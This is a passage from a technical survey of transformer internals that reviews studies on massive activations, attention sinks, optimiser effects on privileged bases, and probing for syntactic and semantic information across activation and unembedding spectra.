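McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained small models and analysed checkpoints of Pythia to see how the extreme values develop. The coordinates that carry these values vary with the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds have no coordinate in common among their top three. In the main run, the three coordinates that are largest at the end of training already lead by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the token's squared length grows from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

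Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, limits the growth. McClendon and colleagues took a model with 51 million parameters near its peak and continued training with and without decay. The median size of the sink token's coordinates kept rising without decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The largest coordinate was noisier and levelled off with decay. Across runs with different decay strengths $\lambda$, the peak size of the largest coordinate was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much decay would halve it. Sun and colleagues also found that a model with 7 billion parameters had a largest activation of 12,275 when trained without weight decay, compared with 3,818 with it.

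In a further test on the 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues made the token's vector too long by the same amount in two ways, enlarging either its largest coordinate alone or its top 16 in proportion. Further training removed 73% of the excess length in one case and 71% in the other. Training therefore seems to control the length of the whole vector, whichever coordinates supply it. Length is also what matters for the spectrum, because the large-norm theorem does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

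It is less clear why training favours a long vector. McClendon and colleagues build on a proposal by Chen and colleagues (2026). Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there, and normalisation weakens the gradient that reaches a vector in proportion to the vector's length. A long vector would therefore protect the sink token from large updates. McClendon and colleagues removed individual coordinates and found that the gradient changed as this relation predicts. But the relation follows from the algebra of normalisation, so confirming it does not show that protection is why the vector grows. McClendon and colleagues also report that when Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients flowing through the values that attention copies between tokens, the massive activations shrank while the sinks remained.

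### Whether massive activations and attention sinks need each other

Massive activations make it easy to form an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when there is nothing useful to fetch. If a vector has a few extreme coordinates, normalisation shrinks the others to nearly zero, which leaves almost the same vector in every text. That vector produces a nearly constant key, and the head can learn queries that match it in these cases.

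Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks require this mechanism by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads that have a sink.

| Change to the standard design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
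| Normalise each block's output as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Use an older MLP design (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Replace the MLPs with attention layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Add a gate to each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Use 8 dimensions per head instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Train only on predictions after the first 1,024 or so tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

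DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately into a limited range, so one extreme coordinate cannot shrink the others. A model using it had more sinks than the standard model, even though its largest activation was 25 times smaller. Training only on predictions late in a text cut the sink ratio by more than two thirds, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, and the two can change in opposite directions. Perplexity barely changed in either case, which supports Sun and colleagues' view that the two occur together largely as a by-product of the standard design.

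The gating results suggest that sinks give a head a way to switch itself off. A gate does this directly by multiplying the head's output by a number computed from the current token's vector. With gates on every head, sinks almost disappeared and the largest activation fell. Gates whose values did not depend on the text had little effect on the sinks. OpenAI's GPT OSS models have a weaker substitute, a learned extra score in each head that receives attention but corresponds to no token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations and sinks on the first token in these models, perhaps because the extra score contributes nothing to the head's output.

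These runs do not directly show how the activation spectrum changes. Gemma-2-2B also normalises the output of each block, and its PC1 share was still 77% with the start token present. A vector whose largest coordinate is 520 can still dominate the spectrum if the other vectors are short enough.

#### Clamping a trained model

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, took three trained models and held their three most extreme coordinates at zero or at a typical value in every layer. The average attention to the first token changed as follows:

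| Model | Before | After clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 |

In a test on eight text sequences, the sinks depended on these coordinates in Llama but apparently not in GPT-2 or Pythia. Li attributes the difference to architecture, because Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating all of each query and key, while GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalisation and handle position differently. That is possible, but the models also differ in size and training data.

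When McClendon and colleagues removed the same three coordinates from Pythia-410M at step 16,000, attention to the sink fell by 0.08, whereas it rose by 0.07 when Li clamped them at the end of training. Both changes are small compared with Llama's, so other parts of the vector or the network must be able to sustain most of Pythia's sinks.

Clamping the extreme coordinates raised the three models' losses by between 4.5 and 10.9, compared with at most 0.18 when Li clamped three random coordinates. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the extreme coordinates must matter for something besides the sinks. These results don't show that every transformer needs them, because a trained network's weights are adapted to the values it normally receives. Sun and colleagues' models learned to work without such extreme values when their training allowed it.

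#### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations serve a function. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which layers could write to and erase from, and a protected stream, which collected the answer and alone supplied the final predictions. If massive activations exist only because one stream has to serve both purposes, the protected stream should have been free of them.

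In a model with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate of the protected stream had a typical size seven times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model. However, that coordinate was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on average. This ratio rose to 4.7 when Vemula penalised the model more heavily for writing to the protected stream.

A simpler explanation, which the design does not rule out, is that the protected stream inherited the outlier from the scratch stream without needing it. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts out as a plain copy, and the scratch stream had an outlier in the same coordinate. Normalising the queries and keys in an otherwise standard model reduced the outlier about as much and also removed its concentration on the first token, with no measurable loss of performance. Vemula trained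 each design with only one random seed.

Slightly reducing the influence of massive activations can improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues removed the coordinates with the largest normalisation weights from the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. This weakened the sinks without eliminating them, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%.

### Adam and the special status of single coordinates

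Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why extreme values fall on single coordinates. The layers could use any rotated set of axes equally well, so a large feature ought to be spread over many coordinates. To measure how concentrated the values are, they computed the kurtosis of the coordinates of one token's vector, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Numbers from a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of 3. A vector of 1,280 coordinates with only one nonzero entry has a kurtosis of about 1,280, and a random rotation would bring it close to 3.

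In a model with 200 million parameters, kurtosis was far above 3. Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes one by one:

- They removed the parts of layer normalisation that depend on the choice of coordinates. The values remained just as extreme.
- They rotated the residual stream of a trained model, along with all the weights that interact with it. The loss hardly changed, so the finished model does not rely on particular coordinates for numerical precision.
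- They trained a model with one fixed rotation between the stream and all the layers. Kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3, but it was high again in the rotated coordinates in which the layers did their computing.
- They trained a model with a different rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes. It learned equally well, and the extreme values almost vanished.

This left Adam as the main suspected cause, because it rescales the update for each weight separately, which makes its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. On its first step, for example, Adam turns a gradient of (3, 4) into a step along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), the step follows the gradient exactly. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both cases. Elhage and colleagues stressed that they had inferred Adam's role by ruling out other causes.

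In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why such comparisons are rare in larger models. McClendon and colleagues cite a larger one, in which Park and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring single coordinates. The usual outliers did not appear.

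None of this shows that Adam makes the activation spectrum uneven, because a rotation can create or remove outlier dimensions without changing the eigenvalues. The four-vector cloud used earlier to introduce eigenvalues has equal variance in both coordinates and a PC1 share of 90%. Rotating it by 45 degrees changes the variances to 9 and 1, so one coordinate now looks like an outlier dimension, but the PC1 share is still 90%. The same applies to Elhage and colleagues' model with one fixed rotation, which is algebraically the ordinary model in rotated coordinates. Its stream has a kurtosis of 3, but its eigenvalues should match those of a model trained without the rotation. Similarly, a model trained with SGD could have a dominant direction as strong as that of a model trained with Adam, but spread across many coordinates.

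### Training for a more even spectrum

Adam does directly affect one form of anisotropy, the common offset of the vocabulary vectors. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk almost removed this offset with Coupled Adam, which uses one average of squared gradients for the whole vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam lowered test loss from 3.03 to 2.97 and raised average accuracy on a set of language tasks from 34.6% to 35.0%. With 760 million parameters and only 5 billion tokens, loss and accuracy were both marginally worse. They conclude that the method helps when there is enough training data.

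The effect on word similarity was much larger. In the 125-million-parameter model, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the cosines of the word vectors rose from about 0.05 to 0.57. Some of this gain may come from making cosine a better measure of similarity, because it reflects little about meaning when a large shared offset dominates it. These results concern the embedding table, so they do not show whether variance became more even in the middle layers.

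To change the residual stream's variance, Rudman and Eickhoff added a loss term that pushed IsoScore\* up or down while fine-tuning three language models on nine tasks. They computed the score from the token vectors of all layers together, so training could make the change in whichever layers it harmed task performance least. Making the spectrum less even tended to improve performance, while making it more even hurt performance on nearly all models and tasks. They also tried a penalty on the mean cosine that Gao and colleagues had introduced and credited with modest gains. This penalty moved the average vector but did not affect isotropy as measured from the covariance.

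Rudman and Eickhoff relate their finding to evidence that networks generalise better when they compress data into fewer dimensions. If a task has only a few possible answers, a network can solve it by increasing the variance along the few directions that separate them, which a penalty on uneven variance discourages. Predicting the next token requires far more distinctions, so the finding may not carry over to pretraining.

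Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, changed the pretraining loss. The standard loss assigns all the target probability to the token that came next. Their method assigns some of it to tokens with a similar grammatical role, so a rare noun receives some when a common noun appears. This counteracts the constant push on rare words that Gao and colleagues described. The resulting models did better on infrequent tokens and were less anisotropic, meaning that their vectors formed a wider cone. Because the method also gives the model information about grammar, the improvement on rare words may not come from the change in geometry.

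The effect of reducing anisotropy seems to depend on which kind is reduced. Removing a common offset from the vocabulary vectors was useful or harmless, but making variance more even during fine-tuning was mostly harmful. Shrinking massive activations did no harm when Sun and colleagues built the change into the model from the start, and extra normalisation slightly improved perplexity.

### Which causes rest on intervention

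The best-supported cause of a dominant direction is that MLPs write extreme values to the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed this step in several models and measured the spectrum directly. Other interventions show that normalisation, gates and weight decay change the size of massive activations. Those changes in size should also affect the spectrum by changing the length of the first token's vector, but the studies measured extreme values and attention, not eigenvalues.

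Controlled comparisons of optimisers show that Adam's separate rescaling produces most of the vocabulary vectors' offset, and that training with Adam aligns extreme values with single coordinates. Adam's effect on the PC1 share is still unknown. Computing the covariance eigenvalues of Caples and Neuhaus's two models would test it directly.

Several other proposed causes are supported only by correlations. For example, Godey and colleagues link sharper attention to drifting queries and keys, and Bernas and colleagues link large gradients to high variance. Li's explanation for why clamping removes sinks in Llama but not in Pythia relies on comparing trained models that differ in many ways. To test it, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with each kind of normalisation and position encoding, then clamp them.

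## Testing parts of the spectrum for syntactic and semantic information

Even a complete explanation of why variance concentrates would not establish what the high-variance directions encode. The most direct test is to project the activations onto different parts of the spectrum, train a probe on each projection, and compare the probes' scores.

### How the test works

The researcher picks a number $k$, for example a tenth of the model's dimensions, and forms a matrix $U_k$ whose columns are the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues. Each activation $x$ then becomes a list of $k$ numbers:

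$$z = U_k^\top x$$

The researcher trains a probe to predict a label, such as part of speech, from $z$, then repeats this with the $k$ eigenvectors that have the smallest eigenvalues. Both parts of the spectrum need the same number of directions, because a probe with more inputs usually scores higher. A probe on $k$ random directions gives the random-direction baseline, and a probe on the full vector shows how much both parts miss.

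Most linear probes penalize large weights, which can make a comparison unfair even between parts of the spectrum of equal size. Suppose one direction takes values near +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and another takes values near +0.1 and −0.1, with noise that is also ten times smaller. Both directions separate nouns from verbs equally well. But the probe needs a weight ten times as large for the second direction, which makes the usual penalty on squared weights a hundred times as large. Unless the researcher rescales the directions first, the probe will tend to underuse those with low variance.

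The results also depend on the type of probe. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranked individual coordinates and trained two types of probe on the highest-ranked, lowest-ranked and randomly ordered ones. In some cases, one type of probe did better with the lowest-ranked coordinates than the other type did with the highest-ranked.

A probe for part of speech can also succeed by recognising words. For example, it can label *the* correctly without any grammatical information, because *the* is always a determiner. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same probe to predict it. The difference between the probe's part-of-speech score and its score on the random labels, called selectivity, shows how much the probe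 does beyond memorising words.

Memorising is a realistic risk, because activations contain a great deal of information about word identity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes on the middle layers of the residual stream could still identify a word's dictionary form with roughly 0.6 to 0.9 accuracy. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) split the variation in activations into a part due to the word's class and a part due to the individual word. When the classes were parts of speech, the individual word accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation. The study first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, so these percentages are not shares of the raw activation spectrum.

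### Frequency and tense in early studies

The first results came from static word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined Word2Vec, GloVe and several similar sets. With the mean subtracted, the variance fell steeply over about the first 10 of 300 principal components and then levelled off. Frequent and rare words occupied visibly different regions in a plot of the first two components. Removing the mean and the top two or three components raised the correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and people's ratings by 2.3 points on average, so those components added more noise than signal when the vectors were used to measure word similarity.

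*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that word frequency also appears in the top two components of multilingual BERT's contextual vectors. A part-of-speech probe on such components could therefore predict part of speech from frequency alone.

Rajaee and Pilehvar tested more directly whether the dominant directions encode grammar. They ran principal component analysis separately on each of their clusters of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa vectors. Most clusters contained punctuation, and others contained very common words. They then took 200 groups of six sentences, where the sentences in a group share a structure but not a meaning, and found the nearest neighbours of each full stop, comma, *the* and *of*. Removing the dominant directions reduced the share of neighbours from the same group, so those directions must contain information about the structure of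 the surrounding sentence.

For verbs, they compared distances between uses of the same verb:

| Model | Same tense, different meaning | Different tense, same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
| BERT | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| RoBERTa | 6.31 | 6.86 |
| GPT-2, dominant directions removed | 9.53 | 9.49 |
| BERT, dominant directions removed | 10.50 | 10.32 |
| RoBERTa, dominant directions removed | 5.00 | 4.89 |

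Changing a verb's tense moved its representation further than changing its meaning did, but removing the dominant directions reversed this. The differences were small, between 4% and 9% before removal and at most 2% after it. In GPT-2, two uses of a verb with the same tense and meaning were on average slightly further apart (48.82) than two with the same tense but different meanings, so raw distance in that model hardly reflects meaning. Tense is also partly a matter of meaning, as the earlier example of *walked* showed.

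### Equal thirds of word vectors

In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compared the two ends of a spectrum, which neither of these studies did. They worked with static word vectors and used both kinds of test. They split 300 components into the top, middle and bottom 100, represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, and trained logistic regression probes. Nine tasks covered sentiment, subjectivity, question type, entailment and paraphrase. Two others tested syntax, one using the depth of a sentence's parse tree and the other using the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree. The table shows one sentiment task and the two syntax tasks.

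| Word vectors and part | Share of variance | Film-review sentiment | Tree depth | Top-level phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, top 100 | 53% | 70.7% | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| GloVe, bottom 100 | 10% | 67.6% | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| Word2Vec, top 100 | 63% | 74.3% | 42.5% | 23.9% |
| Word2Vec, bottom 100 | 15% | 71.4% | 44.6% | 23.7% |
| fastText, top 100 | 75% | 69.4% | 50.7% | 31.2% |
| fastText, bottom 100 | 9% | 66.5% | 56.8% | 30.6% |

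The top third scored higher than the bottom third in 25 of 27 comparisons on the nine general tasks, by 3.1 points on average. On the two syntax tasks, it scored higher in four of six comparisons but 0.9 points lower on average, mostly because of fastText's result on tree depth. These results tend toward the opposite of what we would expect if syntax were at the high-variance end and meaning at the low-variance end. Raunak and colleagues conclude that the syntactic information in a component does not depend on its variance.

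They also trained probes on one component at a time and found no trend in accuracy with component rank. The best component for each syntax task was in the bottom third. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison of thirds because single components barely worked. On the eight-way tree-depth task, their accuracy averaged 18.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

An average of word vectors ignores word order, so the probes could infer a parse tree only from indirect cues, such as which words a sentence contains. On question type, randomly generated word vectors scored 70%, compared with 62% for the top third of GloVe, so that task is weak evidence of what GloVe's directions encode. A static vector is also the same in every sentence where the word appears, so the results may not carry over to a residual stream.

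### Part of speech at the two ends of the unembedding spectrum

Acharya and colleagues ran the equal-size test on transformer activations. They ordered the directions by the unembedding spectrum and trained logistic regression probes on the top and bottom tenths. The data were 500 English sentences with 6,585 usable words and 13 part-of-speech tags.

| Model | Top tenth | Bottom tenth | Random tenth | Full vector | Top minus bottom |
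|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 81.3% | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 83.5% | +5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 83.3% | +1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 85.9% | +1.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 78.1% | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 82.6% | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 78.7% | −1.9 |
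| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.5% | 81.3% | −1.4 |

The top tenth did better in six of the eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 points. (The gap for Qwen3-4B is calculated from unrounded scores.) Acharya and colleagues describe this as a measurable bias of syntax towards the high-variance end and rate the evidence as partial.

The bias looks even smaller when compared with the random tenth, which the top tenth beat by an average of 2.0 points and the bottom tenth by 0.3. The low-variance end therefore does about as well on part of speech as any other tenth, and every tenth scores 19 to 31 points below the full vector. Information about part of speech seems to be spread over most of the space, with slightly more at the top in some models.

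The bottom tenth does well even though it holds only 1.5% to 2.6% of the variance in the unembedding spectrum, compared with 26% to 40% for the top tenth. However, the probes take activations as input, and these may vary a great deal along the directions in the bottom tenth. The experiment therefore does not test the activation spectrum. If the probes penalised large weights, as Acharya and colleagues' probes for concept directions did, the activation variance in each part could also have affected the scores.

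#### The exceptions

Both Qwen 2.5 models reverse the pattern, while Qwen3-4B, which has the same vocabulary, does not. Because the Qwen models are multilingual, Acharya and colleagues looked for an explanation by testing two of them on Chinese text. The bottom tenth did better in both, by 5.1 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 1.3 in Qwen3-4B. The 5.1-point reversal is about as large as the largest gap in the expected direction on English. Language therefore affects the result, but it cannot explain why the Qwen 2.5 models reverse the pattern on English and Qwen3-4B does not.

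They also considered whether Qwen 2.5's unembedding spectrum is too flat for a cutoff at one tenth to separate the two kinds of information. The reversal persisted with cutoffs at 5% and 20%, which is evidence against this. Flatness may still affect the size of the gap, because across the eight models the gap tends to be larger where the top tenth holds more of the variance (rank correlation 0.79). But a flat spectrum could explain only a small gap, not a reversed one. In Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B, the top tenth holds only about half a point more of the variance than in Qwen2.5-3B, yet their gaps are positive.

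Within each model, the gap had the same sign at all three cutoffs. But the three tests use the same words and overlapping sets of directions, so together they provide little more evidence than one test. If the sign were random for each model, six or more of the eight models would still favour the top of the spectrum about 14% of the time. The gaps within single models are statistically significant, but those significance tests treat words as independent. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that resampling whole sentences would be a stronger test.

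#### The missing semantic test

Acharya and colleagues did not test any semantic label on the same parts of the spectrum. They infer where meaning is located from a separate measurement, the location of concept directions. The probing result therefore does not show that the top tenth is richer in syntactic information specifically. If a probe for word meaning also did two points better there, the top tenth would be slightly richer in linguistic information of every kind.

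Researchers could easily run the missing test by giving the nouns a second label, such as animal, food or tool, and training the same probes to predict it from the same parts of the spectrum. A control task would show how much of each probe's score comes from memorising words.

Part of speech is also an unusually easy syntactic property to probe. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed 147 probing studies and found that, after adjusting for other factors, accuracy was about 18 points higher for part of speech and other word-level properties than for hierarchical structure. A test with parse structure might give a different gap, though even a clear result would not show what information the model uses. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that a probe's accuracy in recovering parse structure did not generally explain the model's performance on tests of grammar.

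### Labels that probes can read from the top components

Other studies kept only the top components and compared them with the full vector. This comparison shows whether a label can be read from the high-variance components, but not whether it can also be read from the low-variance ones.

Some of these labels clearly concern meaning. *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* (2019) fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews by sentiment, and news stories and encyclopedia entries by topic. After fine-tuning, five components performed within about one percentage point of the full set on every task. Fine-tuning also raised the share of variance along several leading components. Sentiment and topic can therefore lie along high-variance directions, at least when a model is trained to classify them.

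*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for recognising rhetorical questions. Keeping only the first 64 components barely affected a probe that projects each activation onto the difference between the two classes' averages. The paper argues that the remaining components are unlikely to add much because they hold so little variance.

This inference is doubtful, because that type of probe almost ignores low-variance directions. Suppose the class averages differ by 10 along one direction, where the standard deviation is 20, and by 0.1 along another, where it is 0.02. The classes overlap heavily along the first direction, but the second separates them almost perfectly. The probe gives the directions weights of 10 and 0.1, so the first almost entirely determines its output, and removing the second would leave its score unchanged.

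Grammatical information can also extend beyond the leading components. In *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026), the first 50 of 300 components of Polish word vectors accounted for 55% of the variance and predicted grammatical gender and aspect (roughly, whether a verb presents an action as completed) well. Accuracy neared its maximum only with the first 100 components, which accounted for 73% of the variance.

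Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, make a claim that resembles the hypothesis but concerns a different spectrum, which describes the curvature of the training loss as the weights change. They associate syntax with steep directions and semantics with flat ones, and they study mainly computer code.

### Averaging sentences that share structure or meaning

Researchers can also isolate syntax and meaning without dividing the spectrum. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, averaged the vectors of sentences that share either syntax or meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. Averaging many such sentences should preserve their shared structure and cancel most of the rest.

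They used about 2,100 English sentences of six to ten words, with 96 different part-of-speech sequences. For each sentence, they computed two vectors:

- The syntax average $s$ is the mean over other sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence.
- The meaning average $t$ is the mean over translations of the sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

To represent a sentence, they either joined the vectors of its last few tokens end to end or averaged them. Removing syntax from a sentence vector $x$ means subtracting its component along $s$:

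$$x' = x - \frac{x^\top s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

They removed meaning in the same way, using $t$. They worked mostly on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and used smaller Qwen and Gemma models as a check.

#### What removing each average does

In one test, a linear classifier had to identify a sentence's part-of-speech sequence. The other ranked all the English paraphrases by cosine similarity to a sentence and counted how often the right one was among the top three. The table gives the best score from any layer.

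| Model and test | Nothing removed | Meaning removed | Syntax removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, sequence | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3, paraphrase | 85% | 66% | 90% |
| Qwen2-7B, sequence | 82% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen2-7B, paraphrase | 91% | 66% | 92% |
| Gemma3-12B, sequence | 86% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma3-12B, paraphrase | 55% | 42% | 64% |

Each removal damaged performance on the matching test and left performance on the other intact or slightly better. Removing an average that belonged to a different sentence lowered the scores by only 8 points at most. These results are good evidence that the two tests rely on information in largely different directions.

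The collapse of the sequence test is weak evidence that the removal erased information about the sequence, because Acevedo and colleagues trained the classifier on intact vectors and did not retrain it after the removal. Suppose three sequences have averages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the classifier chooses the largest coordinate. It correctly assigns a sentence with the vector (2, 0.5, 0.3) to the first sequence. Removing the component along that sequence's average leaves (0, 0.5, 0.3), which the classifier assigns to the second. It will misclassify every such sentence, because the removal always takes out the component for the correct sequence. A classifier trained on the altered vectors might still recover the sequence, perhaps even from which component is missing.

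Meaning was harder to remove. Without the meaning average, the right paraphrase was still among the top three for 66% of sentences in DeepSeek-V3. Translations may miss part of what a sentence shares with its paraphrase, including some of the wording, since Acevedo and colleagues allowed a word overlap of up to 65%. The table gives the best layer in each case, so the score after removal may also come from a layer where the meaning average captures less.

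Acevedo and colleagues used a second measure, which tests whether sentences that are close together have paraphrases that are also close together. Removing the syntax average lowered this neighbourhood similarity, most clearly in the central layers, even though it improved results on the paraphrase test. Removing meaning hardly affected either syntactic test. This suggests that syntax may depend less on meaning than meaning does on syntax, but the conflict between the two semantic tests makes this uncertain.

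#### How large the two components are

To measure the size of each component, Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the overall mean and computed the share of a sentence vector's squared length that lies along its average. For syntax this is

$$\frac{(x^\top s)^2}{\|x\|^2\,\|s\|^2}$$

In DeepSeek-V3, the syntax share was larger in the first layers and the meaning share was larger in the central layers, where the two together reached about 40%. Most of each vector therefore belonged to neither. Joining the token vectors end to end gave syntax a larger share, and averaging them gave meaning a larger share. This fits the earlier argument that averaging over tokens weakens whatever changes from word to word.

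The two shares aren't fully comparable. The syntax average comes from unrelated sentences, while the meaning average comes from translations of the sentence it is compared with, and these can also share its topic and some of its structure. In the first layers, words from different languages may still have quite different vectors, so a translation average could miss meaning that is already present.

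The order was similar during the training of Pythia-6.9B. The syntax share had risen sharply by step 512 of 143,000 and peaked very early, at up to about half of the squared length. The meaning share grew later and mostly in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues see this as further evidence that models encode the two separately.

The early peak may simply reflect vectors concentrated in a few directions. If two centred vectors are drawn independently from the same distribution, their expected squared cosine is roughly one divided by the participation ratio. With a participation ratio of 2, an unrelated average would therefore capture about half of a sentence's squared length. Li and colleagues found that Pythia's vectors collapse onto a few directions during the warmup phase, which includes step 512. Measuring the share captured by averages from the wrong part-of-speech sequence would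 show how much of the peak is related to syntax.

#### What the shares imply about the spectrum

Acevedo and colleagues did not compute a spectrum, but the number of syntax averages partly limits where syntax can lie in it. The 96 averages span at most 96 directions. When these directions hold half of the squared length in a model with 4,096 dimensions, some of them must have high variance, because 96 directions would hold only about 2% if variance were equal in all directions.

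No such limit applies to meaning, because each of the roughly 2,000 sentences has its own meaning average. Those averages could concentrate in a few high-variance directions or spread over hundreds of low-variance ones, and a large meaning share in the central layers is compatible with both. Acevedo and colleagues also clipped the most extreme 5% of activation values at each end, so the shares apply to a modified spectrum. The clipping would remove most of the effect of massive activations.

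## Where concept directions lie in the spectrum

A probe trained on one part of the spectrum shows whether that part contains enough information to predict a label. Researchers can instead start with a direction that represents a known contrast, such as singular versus plural, and measure where it lies in the spectrum. This method needs no cutoff, such as the top tenth, and works the same way for grammatical and semantic contrasts. But the result depends heavily on what the direction is compared with, because the usual measures place even a random direction towards the low-variance end.

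### From word pairs to a score

Acharya and colleagues located 27 contrasts in 17 models that had received no assistant training. Each contrast is a list of 4 to 228 word pairs that differ in the same way, as *walk* and *walked* do, and most of the words are single tokens. They turned these lists into directions in three ways:

- For the difference of means, they subtracted the last-layer activation of one word from that of its partner and averaged over the pairs. They did this in all 17 models.
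- For sparse autoencoders, they found the dictionary entries whose activity differed most between the two sides and took the directions of those entries. This covered three models.
- For probes, they trained a logistic regression to tell the two sides apart and took its weights as the direction. They tried this in three models, and it worked in two.

They then compared each direction $v$ with the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the unembedding spectrum, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how strongly the output scores respond to each direction. The energy of $v$ at $u_i$ is the fraction of its squared length that lies along $u_i$. They add up energy and variance from the high-variance end:

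$$E_i = \frac{(v^\top u_i)^2}{\|v\|^2}, \qquad C(k) = \sum_{i\leq k} E_i, \qquad V(k) = \frac{\sum_{i\leq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Plotting $C$ against $V$ gives the energy curve, which rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The Gini score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, and is negative if the curve runs mostly below it. The spectral centre of mass is the value of $V$ at which $C$ reaches one half.

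These two numbers are more closely related than their names suggest. Each eigenvector occupies an interval on the horizontal axis, from $V(i-1)$ to $V(i)$. Let $m_i$ be the midpoint of that interval, so that positions run from 0 at the high-variance end to 1 at the low-variance end. If straight lines join the points of the curve, then

$$\text{Gini score} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \sum_i E_i\, m_i$$

The Gini score is therefore one half minus the average position of the energy, and the centre of mass is the median position.

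### Why a random direction scores as low-variance

Suppose a spectrum has eigenvalues 7, 1, 1 and 1, and a vector has a quarter of its energy along each eigenvector. The cumulative variance is 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, while the cumulative energy is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The area under the energy curve is 0.275 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini score is −0.225. The centre of mass is 0.8. Both measures place the vector towards the low-variance end, even though its energy is spread equally, because three of the four eigenvectors lie in the last 30% of the variance.

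A random direction in $d$ dimensions has on average $1/d$ of its energy along each eigenvector, so its expected score is that of a vector with exactly $1/d$ of its energy along each. This score equals minus half the Gini coefficient of the eigenvalues, which measures how uneven the spectrum is. In the example, the Gini coefficient is 0.45.

A vector scores exactly zero only if its energy is distributed in proportion to the eigenvalues, here 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The rows of the unembedding matrix have roughly that distribution on average, because the spectrum is computed from them. Zero is therefore a sensible reference point for a row of that matrix, but there is no reason to expect a vector from another source to score zero.

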